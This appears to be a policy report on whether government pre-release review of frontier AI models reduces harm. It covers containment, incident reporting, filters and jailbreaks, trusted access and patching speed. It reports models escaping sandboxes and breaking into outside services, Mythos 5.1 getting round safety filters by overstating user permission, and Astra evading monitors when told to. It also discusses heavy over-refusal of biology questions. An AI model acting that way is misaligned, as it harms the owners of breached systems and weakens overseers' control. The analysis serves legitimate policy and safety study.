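Slower government approval would probably not have prevented these incidents. If officials had refused to clear GPT-5.6 on 8 July, OpenAI could still have run it in the same hacking test that week. The research prototype that did most of the damage was never going to be submitted for approval. The Claude incidents happened in tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release, and the Australian incident happened during training and evaluation. In the British case, the models had already been released and a government was testing them.

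While officials were deciding on GPT-5.6, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If officials had required a list of recent security events, they might have learned of this three days before clearing the model and asked whether the tests should continue. This is the most plausible way the review could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI's incident response leaders had not grasped how significant the agents' communication was, so officials might have received only a short note about a fault that staff had fixed.

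Mythos 5 is a similar case. The test logs probably already contained a record of its attack in June, when the Commerce Department was examining whether the model was safe enough to stay on sale, but apparently nobody had read it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Once Anthropic searched its test logs, it found its first three incidents within a day or so. Officials could therefore ask a developer to search its own logs before release, as further evidence, without adding much time to a 30-day review. The developer would need to repeat the search, because Anthropic's first one missed another incident.

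### The argument for releasing more slowly

GPT-5.6 is the best example for those who want slower release. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach 13 days after the government cleared the model. If the review had lasted two weeks longer, officials would have known that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in it, and could have asked for proof that the public safeguards would stop the model from doing the same for a customer.

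But that would have been lucky. Several of the other incidents took months to find, and the January one was not discovered until August. Even the 90-day review in the draft executive order would have ended before then. Waiting exposes such problems only if someone looks for them in the meantime.

A better argument is that approval gives a government leverage. Companies want to sell their models, so officials could refuse to approve a new one until the developer had shown that its research systems were secure and had explained its recent incidents. This condition could cover everything the developer runs, including prototypes it will never sell. It would delay careless companies more than careful ones, which would give companies a better incentive than a fixed delay for all of them.

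The leverage works only on a developer with something to release. Slower approval can also keep a company's strongest model in internal use for longer, where it may run with fewer safeguards and outsiders can't see what it does. OpenAI says limited internal use of its long-running model, the one behind the Erdős result, revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed. Internal use therefore helps developers find problems, but it is also where those problems first cause harm.

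### The argument for rules on internal use

Existing rules only partly cover AI models that companies use internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. This rule did not cover the two models that broke into Hugging Face because neither had that rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. OpenAI has since voluntarily gone further with *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, which has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release.

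Rules on containment would address the most common fault in the incidents. They could require a developer to verify that a test network is sealed before running a model with its safeguards off, to monitor the run live, and to have a working shutdown. An outside check before training resumes after a serious escape might have caught the gap that remained in August. These measures cost money, as OpenAI's 20% shows, and too much isolation could make hacking tests less realistic. Inspectors would also need access to some of the industry's most closely guarded systems, which is much more intrusive than testing a finished product.

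Incident reporting is easier to require, and the Australian case shows how much it could achieve. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got into a government health statistics site on 18 June, that OpenAI found out in mid-August, and that it notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

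The government learned of the intrusion after 84 days. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice it, then a little under four weeks to send the email. A strict reporting deadline would have removed most of the second delay but wouldn't have shortened the first, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected. In November Australia accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). American legislators have responded with bills.

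A deadline alone could also produce hasty, mistaken reports. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began looking, and got an important part of the cause wrong. That is a reason to require a prompt first notice, followed by a fuller report and access to the transcripts for independent investigators. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying soon after the breach that OpenAI should share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

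On balance, the incidents are much better evidence for rules on containment, monitoring and reporting than for a longer wait before release. Hosted models reach customers with safeguards that would have stopped most of what went wrong, according to the companies' own tests. Outside experts should check those tests, but they can do so within the existing review period.

Open-weight models are the exception because anyone who downloads one can run it without safeguards or monitoring on a machine connected to the internet, in conditions close to those of these incidents. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last chance to prevent this kind of incident, but the American framework excludes these models.

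## Can a model's scientific ability be released while its hacking ability is held back?

A government could clear a model quickly for research and slowly for security work if the developer could open one use to the public and keep the other closed. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. Both companies restricted what users could get the model to do but left the hacking ability in the model.

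### Why the abilities are hard to separate inside a model

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with complex software, calling it "a direct result of that broader capability". Suppose a research group asks a model to check a program that reads brain scans. The model must check what happens when a file is longer than the program expects. If the program writes past the end of its memory, the bug is also a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, so the same reasoning finds both. A model that couldn't notice such errors would be a worse programmer, and a lot of science now depends on code.

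Persistence in science is no easier to separate from persistence in hacking. OpenAI's Erdős model used persistence both to work on open problems and to find a way out of its sandbox.

Models also develop abilities that nobody trained them for, and these are hard for developers to leave out. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialist protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task.

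Requests are easier to separate than abilities. A request to prove a theorem about prime numbers looks nothing like a request to break into a server, even if the model uses the same abilities for both. Controls on use depend on this difference, so they probably work best in sciences whose questions are furthest from anything dangerous.

### Four kinds of control

Developers start by training the model to refuse certain requests. The refusals are part of the weights, so they apply wherever the model runs, at least until someone retrains it.

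Filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. A small probe checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and flags any exchange that seems to concern cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it.

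Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". If someone tricks the filter slightly, the answer they get comes from inside the margin and is unlikely to be dangerous. A wider margin makes serious misuse harder, but it also blocks more honest users.

Identity checks let a developer treat the same request differently depending on who makes it. OpenAI requires a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key for individual access to Daybreak, its programme for defenders. These checks make it harder to use a stolen account or hide behind a false name, but a vetted person can still misuse the model.

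A developer can offer two versions of a model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built by training GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less and do better at specialised security tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Completion rose only to 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, the programme's basic tier, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Trained refusals therefore stopped nearly all of these requests even without the filters. However, the published examples are plainly worded, and filters may matter more when somebody disguises what they want.

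### Fable for the public, Mythos for partners

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to secure important software. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that new members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria.

Anthropic announced that expansion about a week before launching Fable 5. It wrote then that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. At the launch, it described its safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic changed its mind quickly, but it had earlier called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it released Fable with filters that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise.

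Fable 5's filters pass questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the system notifies users when Opus 4.8 has answered. The filters also check for distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers.

The 5.1 system card shows how much the two versions can differ. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on known Firefox flaws, although the test left out some of the browser's protections. The filters on Fable 5.1 intervened in every hacking test, so Anthropic judged Fable no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8.

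Mythos has gradually become easier to get. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. This lets business customers use the model to find flaws without being able to prompt it freely. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an older scheme with a single three-tier programme (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that individual researchers can apply for the defensive tier, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows simulated attacks.

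The public version, Fable 5.2, has done original science. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two open problems about black holes that the model solved. One needed a calculation that physicists had begun in 2003 but found too laborious to finish, and Fable completed it largely on its own. Fable's filters don't cover black holes, so the separation worked as intended for these physicists.

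### Astra for the public, with fewer refusals for a few

Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

More than two months after Astra's launch, OpenAI had still not extended these functions to Daybreak Blue as planned. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, by then updated to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, gives these levels of access:

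| Access | Who can apply | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | No |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Full safeguards | No |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Yes, some with separate approval |

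A defender with Blue access must choose between the strongest model with full safeguards and a weaker one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue. The delay may be sensible, given what Astra can do, but it was the company's decision, not the result of a government review.

### How well do the safeguards hold?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so it is far more serious than one that unlocks a single answer. Most of the published tests come from the developers, including these results for Fable 5 and Astra:

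| Test | What the testers did | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 | Ran the tasks with filters on | No progress on any task | Nobody tried to evade the filters |
| An outside partner's test, Fable 5 | Sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | Complied with none | Did not cover long conversations |
| Public bug bounty, Fable 5 | Searched for a universal jailbreak for over 1,000 hours | Found none | Attackers can spend much longer |
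| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | Searched for a universal jailbreak for a short time | Made progress towards one | Ended before a clear result |
| OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra | Sent the company's set of hacking requests | Refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Seems to measure trained refusals without filters |

The bug bounty is less impressive than it sounds. A team of 25 would put in 1,000 hours in one working week, and a government or a large criminal group could fund many times that. The institute's partial progress in a short session is a better guide to what a skilled attacker might manage. Anthropic expects people to find some jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can react in time.

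OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate means that about one request in twelve got through, compared with two in five for the older model. That rate can still be too low to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not independent, though, and the filters would catch some of them. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts may become harder.

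Amazon researchers ran the most consequential test, which Anthropic had not organised. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed the export controls that took both models offline in June. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the researchers got past the filter but did not reach any of the abilities it was meant to restrict.

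Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It reported that government testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account of a dispute over its own product, but Anthropic is right that the response to a jailbreak should depend on its severity, because officials who withdraw a model over any jailbreak would eventually withdraw every model. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker could use them and how easy they are to find.

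### Who bears the cost of the restrictions?

The new filter also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security workers were already meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, need help with the kind of task that OpenAI's public model completed only 1.5% of the time.

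Some scientists lost more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" was answered by the weaker model. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions affected is an average, so it doesn't show how often the filter affected biologists. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and the filter intervened in all of those and no others, the average would be 4%, even though no biologist could use the model for work.

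Biology is hard to filter because useful research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about such toxins would have blocked some of that research, but someone trying to make a poison could also claim to be developing a drug.

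In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Pogorelec reports that biology blocks fell a further 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If both reductions applied to the same kinds of question, about 9% of the original blocks would remain. The reductions help patients asking about test results and students learning biology, but the remaining blocks cover most biology research. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

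Anthropic's own staff had no such limit. Its protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, and one study yielded strong drug candidates for 9 of its 14 targets. The company later opened a verification programme for life scientists, but laboratories must use a weaker model until they are accepted. This may matter fairly little for protein design, since Opus 4.8 did almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's binder experiment, but other kinds of biology may depend more on the newest model.

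Extra safety checks can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with hacking or biology. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might pause or stop harmless tasks, including some that take an agent a long time. A mathematician who leaves a model searching for a proof overnight could be interrupted this way.

Small organisations have more trouble getting through the vetting. A rural hospital with one person running its computers may not have time to apply, and OpenAI doesn't let individuals apply for Red access. The hospital could still hire a security firm that has access, because OpenAI allows approved users to test systems whose owners have authorised it. Through its Cyber Mission, Anthropic has tried to reach some of those left out. It now offers free scans to open-source projects, and sends engineers as well as models to help defend power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic,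 2026). This gets help to more defenders without giving each of them unrestricted access to a model.

### Open weights, stolen weights and models that overstep

Filters and identity checks work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers of open-weight models therefore can't rely on these safeguards to release a model's scientific ability while withholding its hacking ability. They would have to remove the hacking ability from the weights, where it is hardest to separate from the model's other abilities.

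Stolen weights create the same problem. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. A company that offers only the restrained version to the public still has to guard it as closely as the unrestrained one. A competitor could also, more slowly, copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation, and then publish the copy without safeguards. Anthropic's distillation filter is meant to prevent this, but Anthropic has not published how often it succeeds.

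Controls on users also do little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Even a careful hospital that passes an identity check can run an agent that attacks something it shouldn't. Trusted access may increase this danger, since vetted users run models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this when it expanded Daybreak, and advised customers to keep such models away from the open internet and sensitive live systems.

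A model may try to get around the safeguards. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. This happened in less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

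Filters give some protection if they examine a model's actions as well as the user's words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes monitors that cover all public use involving tools and can stop a task midway. But it also reports that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to. Even with good controls on users, officials would need separate evidence that the model stays within its limits.

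### What could officials approve separately?

The US government has already approved two versions of one model at different times. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations, five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. Officials presumably cleared Mythos 5 first because they knew who would be using it. A government could also do the reverse, quickly approving a well-filtered public version and taking longer to decide who should get the unfiltered one.

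Filtering a hosted model removes most of the conflict between speed and caution in mathematics and physics. Hardly any work in those fields needs the abilities that the filters block, so the public version can be both useful and fairly safe. Filtering helps much less in biology and security research, where useful and dangerous requests look alike. Researchers in those fields need faster vetting, because faster approval mostly gives them a model that won't help them.

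Separating a model's abilities can save more time than shortening its review. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed Fable's general release by "weeks or months", whereas the government's review lasts at most 30 days. The company accepted a crude filter instead, which gave programmers and physicists the model sooner but mainly disadvantaged biologists.

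Approval would then depend more on the filters than on the model, and developers keep changing filters after release. Anthropic tightened Fable's cybersecurity filter in June, then reduced blocking in August, September and November. It says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 despite about 55% fewer blocks. Blocks could fall because the filter raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more attacks, and officials who had tested only the June version could not tell which had happened.

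## What does a month of delay buy, and what does it cost?

Filters work poorly when useful and dangerous requests look alike. A government can respond by delaying the model's release for everyone. During a month's delay, software makers can repair flaws before attackers get the model, testers can look for weak safeguards, and officials can learn more about the danger. But these benefits depend on somebody doing the work. If the model sits unused on the developer's servers for 30 days, the public goes without it for a month and gains nothing in return.

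### How many flaws can defenders fix in a month?

Delay protects software only if defenders have the model while attackers don't. The defenders then have to find a flaw, confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, write a patch and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is the best example of what early access can do. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 30 a month over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better techniques for running the models as well as better models, so early access doesn't explain all of it. Mozilla also employs engineers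 who can fix the bugs, which many software projects can't afford.

The other members of Project Glasswing found flaws at a similar pace. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects with Mythos Preview, which found 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. People had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

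Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws nobody has patched yet, so the typical wait is probably longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the Glasswing project began. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. In May the dashboard had listed 97 (Openwall, 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed between 105 and 324 more in a little over three months, or roughly 30 to 100 a month. Even at the faster pace, they would need more than a year and a half to fix the flaws Anthropic had already reported. Both counts may leave out unannounced repairs.

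OpenAI runs a similar effort, Patch the Planet, as part of its Daybreak programme. Its experts develop and test a patch before asking maintainers to accept it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 661 patches for 1,885 issues, and maintainers have accepted 458 of the patches. The share is much higher than Anthropic's, perhaps because a volunteer can check a finished patch faster than they can write one. But the two companies may start counting at different stages.

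| Programme | When counted | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, after access to Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not given | 423 |
| Glasswing partners' own software | May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious ones | Not given |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 23,019, with 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | About five months after the April launch | 26,153, with about 2,550 reported to maintainers | 202 or 421 |
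| OpenAI's open-source programme | Undated | 1,885 | 458 |

These totals don't measure how much harm the repairs prevented. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims.

Many repairs also didn't need the newest model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, companies used it with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to do it. Companies that can fix their own code but haven't yet used the current model would gain little from a longer delay of the next one.

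### From the patch to the user

Executive Order 14409 also ordered the creation of a national clearinghouse to coordinate this work. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, with support from other departments, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how many its participants have fixed.

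*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, though they said it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security, a consultancy, pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its own participants. If two participants find the same flaw, the maintainer need only receive one report, but a researcher outside the scheme may still send another.

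A patch protects users only after they install it, and they have many to install. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) lists 622 vulnerabilities covered by Microsoft's July release and another 427 in the software underneath its browser. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on their systems that attackers were known to be using. Repairs were also taking longer than before.

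Publishing a patch can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which an open-weight model turned published security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A month of intensive patching therefore protects organisations that update quickly and may expose those that don't.

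Small hospitals are likely to be among the slow ones. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien report a warning from experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that giving a powerful model to a hospital with a small security team won't make the hospital safer without suitable tools and technical help. A month of early access is worth much more to Mozilla than to such a hospital.

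The order's 30-day review comes before trusted partners get the model, so it gives them no time to patch anything. Theo Bearman, one of the institute's researchers, wants agencies to use the model defensively during this period. He also supports longer reviews, because outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies gave them. But he adds that the framework should specify how companies must act on the testers' findings. If a company can ignore the findings and launch on the planned date, the extra testing benefits the public very little.

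### How soon do other models catch up?

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get the same ability from another model, most likely an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

How long they have depends on which ability you measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general scores and found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier estimates were slightly longer than Kimi's 93 days. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months.

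Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its October estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity index. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On short hacking tasks, an earlier GLM model matched closed models released four months before it, but on a long attack against a simulated network it matched only one released almost seven months before it.

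A single benchmark can give a different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. This fits AISI's finding that open models are closest to the frontier on narrow tasks and further behind on attacks with many steps.

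If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in March or early April 2027. This forecast is rough, since AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April.

Safeguards on such a model might be weak or absent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, the version AISI tested, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. By AISI's estimate, a long attack on its test network also cost less with GLM-5.2 ($46) than with similar closed models (about $85). An attempt of the same length cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, but didn't get as far.

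Holding back an American model may delay the date when open models catch up if their developers rely on distillation, since they can't copy a model's answers until they can use it. If the date doesn't move, the hold shortens the time defenders have to prepare, except for partners who already have the model. A 30-day hold removes 15% of that time if open models would catch up about 200 days after an undelayed release, and almost a third if they would take Raschka's 93 days.

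### Would delay help China?

In late June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected to the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he wrote that Trump had been right to seek victory in the AI race by being pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The worry is that customers who can't get the newest American model will choose a Chinese one, giving China the sales and influence.

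Investors could make the effect larger by lowering the valuations of American AI companies, which would make it harder for those companies to pay for the next model. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish". RANE, a risk intelligence firm, also warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell abroad.

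Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a broader version of the argument before any of these reviews. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and contrasted its cheap energy with Western cynicism and the prospect of 50 sets of state rules in America. He soon softened the prediction. Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia profits from faster development and wants to sell chips in China.

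On Raschka's figures, a 30-day government review of each new model would cut the American lead that customers see from 93 days to about 63. If a company planned to release models on 1 January, 1 April and 1 July, customers would get each one 30 days late. The delays wouldn't add up to 90 days, because the company could train the next model while officials examined the last one. The lead would shrink further only if reviews made companies lose enough money, or enough experience with users, to slow their later models.

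The company would keep its full lead, since it can use the model internally during the review. The rivalry argument is therefore stronger about lost sales than about lost ability.

Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety work and published them only after evaluation with vetted security partners. No American official required this. Two weeks is far too short to repair most of the flaws such a model might find.

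Some of the people Axios interviewed objected less to review than to its unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A fixed 30-day review might harm American companies less than one that usually takes ten days but could take sixty, because they could plan launches around a known end date.

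Sacks predicted earlier that rival models would catch up in hacking within about six months. If he is right, delay is useful for only about that long, and keeping an American model off the market for a year would leave attackers with an equivalent for the second half of the year. But defenders would also need early access more urgently, and partners can have that access before the public does.

### What changes when open models are exempt?

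The American review applies only to closed models, which weakens the case for delaying them. An attacker who can't use a closed model during its review can download the best open one. An honest customer may do the same and end up with a model that officials haven't tested and can't recall. A developer could also avoid the review by publishing the weights, although it would give up the revenue from being the only seller.

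Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, as saying the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. He thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating AI.

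The defence of the exemption is that a voluntary process would never have reached those models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios that such a process was the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, another Chinese family of models. Restricting their use in America would require other measures, such as limits on government purchases. Even these would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading the weights.

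Ending the exemption would therefore mainly affect American developers of open models. By Raschka's figures, their best model is about six months behind the frontier, so it probably adds little if any danger at present. The exemption would become much riskier if an American company published the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones, because officials would have no review in which to object.

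### When is a month worth it?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Let p be the chance that releasing the model now leads to serious harm, and H the cost of that harm. The share of the expected harm that a month's delay would avert is f. The benefit of having the model a month sooner, including its scientific uses, is B. Delay pays if

$$p \times H \times f > B$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of access is worth $2 billion, a serious attack would cost $100 billion, and a month of preparation would avert 30% of the expected harm. The preparation is then worth $30 billion multiplied by the chance of an attack, so delay is worthwhile if that chance is above about 6.7%.

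| Invented case | B | H | f | Delay pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 billion | $100 billion | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| Stronger model, with harm growing faster | $4 billion | $400 billion | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| Stronger model, with benefits growing faster | $8 billion | $200 billion | 0.3 | 13.3% |
| Starting case, but little happens during the month | $2 billion | $100 billion | 0.03 | 66.7% |

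In the second case the model is twice as useful, yet a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify waiting. People who want faster approval because a model makes discoveries are focusing on B, while people who want slower approval because it breaks into systems are focusing on H. They can both be right about the quantity they focus on, and whether approval should be faster or slower depends on which quantity grows faster from one model to the next.

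The last row may matter more in practice. Nobody knows the value of f, but the patching figures suggest it varies a great deal. It could be fairly high if companies like Mozilla have the model and attackers have nothing comparable. It is close to zero if the file waits in a queue, and could be negative if the delay mostly keeps the model from defenders while attackers use an open one.

H should include only harm that wouldn't happen without the release. If an attacker could do the same damage with a model already available for download, H should exclude it. Similarly, B should include only the benefits the new model adds to those of the previous one. Advocates on both sides tend to count total harms or total benefits instead.

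The calculation also leaves out the value of learning more about p before deciding. Suppose officials think there is a three-in-four chance that p is 1% and a one-in-four chance that it is 17%. Their average estimate is 5%, below the 6.7% needed to justify a delay in the starting case, so they should release the model. But suppose they could find out which value is right with a one-week test that costs $0.5 billion in lost benefits. If p turned out to be 17%, they would hold the model for a month and gain $5.1 billion (17% of $30 billion) minus the $2 billion cost of the delay, or $3.1 billion. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth almost $0.8 billion, more than the test costs.

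So a week's review can be worthwhile even when officials expect to approve the model, but only if the test can tell the two cases apart and officials are willing to withhold approval after a bad result.

### Does waiting teach us about the danger?

Economists have studied this question for longer delays. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back, so they suffer lasting damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows.

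Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. The benefit of using it a little earlier comes now, when it is less productive, while the damage would last for years and would be greater the faster the technology grew. This gives advocates of slower approval a good answer to the claim that we lose more by waiting when progress is rapid.

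The result depends on three assumptions: the damage is large and grows with productivity, industries can't fully reverse their choice, and people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If every industry could switch back at no cost as soon as something went wrong, there would be little reason to wait. A hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, is closer to that case than an open-weight one, but withdrawing it doesn't undo a theft that has already happened.

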